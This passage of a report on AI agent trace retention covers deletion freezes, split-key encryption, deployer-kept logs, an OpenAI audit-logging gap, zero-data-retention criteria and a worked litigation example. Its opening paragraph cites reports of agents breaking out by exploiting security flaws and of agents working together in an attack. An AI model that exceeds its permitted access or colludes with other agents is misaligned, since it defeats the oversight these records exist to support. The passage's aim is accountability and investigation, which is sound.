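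Freezing deletion in response to an alert fails when there is no alert or when people misjudge it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws, and failed to act on them. The freeze should therefore start before anyone decides whether the alert is serious. It should also cover more than the agent that triggered the alert, because agents may be working together, as Wijk and colleagues found in the Hugging Face attack.

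If false alarms often paused deletion, traces would be kept longer than intended. Limiting each pause to, say, 60 days would reduce this problem, provided that someone reviews each pause before it ends.

#### Locking the traces away

A company could keep traces for longer but encrypt them and split the key between two people, such as the head of security and the privacy officer. No employee could then browse the traces alone out of curiosity, and a thief who stole only the encrypted files could not read them.

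Splitting the decryption key between two holders does little against a court order, because a judge can order both to cooperate. It also makes routine monitoring harder, so a company would have to check traces before encrypting them or take longer to detect problems. If one holder loses their half, the company has in effect deleted the archive.

Some companies store logs in a form that nobody can alter, as AWS recommends for compliance records. This makes the trace much better evidence, but it also makes personal data in the log harder to erase when the company must do so. Encrypting each person's data with a separate key partly solves this problem, because the company can destroy one person's key and leave the rest of the log readable.

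#### Relying on the deployer's own copy

If the deployer keeps its own traces, the provider can delete its copy quickly, so fewer companies hold the data. A company that loses its copy can also avoid sanctions if another copy survives.

The weakness of relying on the deployer to keep logs is that it may have the most to hide. It may also be a small business that never checks whether its logging works. Even a large company can lose logs by accident, as a failure at OpenAI shows.

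In November 2025 OpenAI split an internal service into several smaller ones. Engineers did not set one configuration value correctly for a new service, and that service stopped recording some audit events, such as the creation and deletion of API keys. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of events. It learned of the problem from customers on February 19, 2026, about three months later, and fixed it in under two and a half hours.

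OpenAI could rebuild some of the missing entries from other databases, but not the field recording who made each change and from which IP address. For some kinds of change, it could recover only the latest version. A customer investigating a stolen key from that period might learn that the key had been created, but not by whom. OpenAI advised customers to consider using their own identity and change logs as a second source.

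These logs don't contain agents' prompts or outputs, but the same mistake could affect a trace, and keeping traces longer can't recover an entry that the software never wrote. OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in the number of events. A deployer could do the same for its traces and occasionally try to reconstruct an old run to find missing fields before an investigator needs them.

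#### Limiting who gets zero data retention

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that providers set strict criteria for zero data retention, mainly as a preventive measure, because fewer customers could then misuse a model without leaving records at the provider. It also recommends keeping logs longer, even if no incident has occurred, when an agent makes financial decisions, uses someone's accounts to buy things or handles information about weapons.

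Providers approve customers for zero data retention, but the risk depends on the agent. One hospital may need zero data retention for an assistant that summarizes patients' records and also run an agent that orders medicines. Refusing the hospital would expose patients' data for little benefit, and approving everything would leave the provider with no record of the medicine orders. Strict criteria could also push some customers to run open models on their own machines, where no provider sees anything.

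Providers would do better to grant zero data retention only to customers that keep their own record of what their agents do. A provider could ask for proof that the record exists without reading it. The customer could still delete the record later, but it could no longer claim that it had never considered keeping one.

### A complaint on day 10

Suppose a property manager uses an agent to write to tenants, and the agent's monitoring vendor deletes each trace 15 days after the run. On day 0 the agent emails one tenant's bank details to another because it saved the wrong email address in its memory on day −4. On day 10 the first tenant discovers the leak, complains and says she will sue.

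| When the company stops deletion | Oldest surviving trace | What the traces can show |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10, with an automatic freeze | Day −4 | The leak, and how the wrong address got into the agent's memory |
| Day 12, with a legal hold | Day −2 | The leak, and that the address came from the agent's memory |
| Day 20, with a legal hold | Day 6 | Neither the leak nor its cause |

The tenant's threat starts the duty to preserve on day 10. Reed Smith's *The hidden litigation risk of disappearing messages* describes this as an affirmative duty, so the company can't wait for her lawyer to ask for the trace. A hold on day 12 saves the trace of the leak three days before the vendor would have deleted it, but the vendor had already deleted the trace from day −4 on day 11. A court would probably excuse that loss, because two days is a short time to find the right setting at an outside vendor.

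A hold on day 20 comes too late to save the trace of the leak, which is deleted on day 15, five days after the company should have acted. The company should immediately ask the model's provider for a copy of the prompts, which the provider may still have unless the company has zero data retention.

The penalty would depend largely on why the company let the trace be deleted. A message on day 13 telling an engineer to let it expire would be strong evidence of the "specific intent" required for an adverse inference (Allman, 2024). An oversight would probably lead to a milder measure.

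The result also depends on what the tenant said. If she had asked only for an apology on day 10 and first mentioned a lawyer on day 18, the company might have had no duty to preserve anything when the vendor deleted the trace.

With a 30-day window, the vendor would have kept the trace from day −4 until day 26 and the trace of the leak until day 30, so even the hold on day 20 would have saved both.
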